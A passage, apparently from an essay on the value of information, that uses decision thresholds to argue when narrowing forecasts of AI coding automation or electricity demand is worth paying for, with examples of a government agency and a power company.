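Now suppose that a shortage would cost $1 billion and the uncertainty about demand is the same as before. The company should then build whenever the chance of high demand is above 10%. That chance is 14% even after a prediction of low demand, so the company builds whatever the study finds, and the 80% study is worth nothing.

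The same test applies to the AI Futures Project's dates. A government agency might need 18 months to train staff who can evaluate an Automated Coder, and want them ready by mid-2028 if the chance of one by then is at least 10%. In August, all three authors put the chance of one by June 2027 at 10% or more. The agency should therefore start training now whichever author is right, and it gains nothing from settling why their medians differ by more than two years. A company deciding whether to sign a three-year contract for programmers might gain a lot from settling that question.

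Where the date does matter, it makes sense to start with the inputs that move it most and that a study could realistically narrow. In the speed-up calculation, varying the current speed-up across its plausible values moves the Automated Coder's arrival by 20 months, while raising the required speed-up from 20 to 32 moves it by less than four months. A careful trial of how much AI speeds up programmers would therefore help more than further debate about the required speed-up. In a table like the Longterm Wiki's, the variable with the widest range may be the wrong one to study first. The power company has no reason to pay for a better forecast of how many Americans name AI as the country's main problem, but it might pay for a local poll if residents could vote to stop the data centre.
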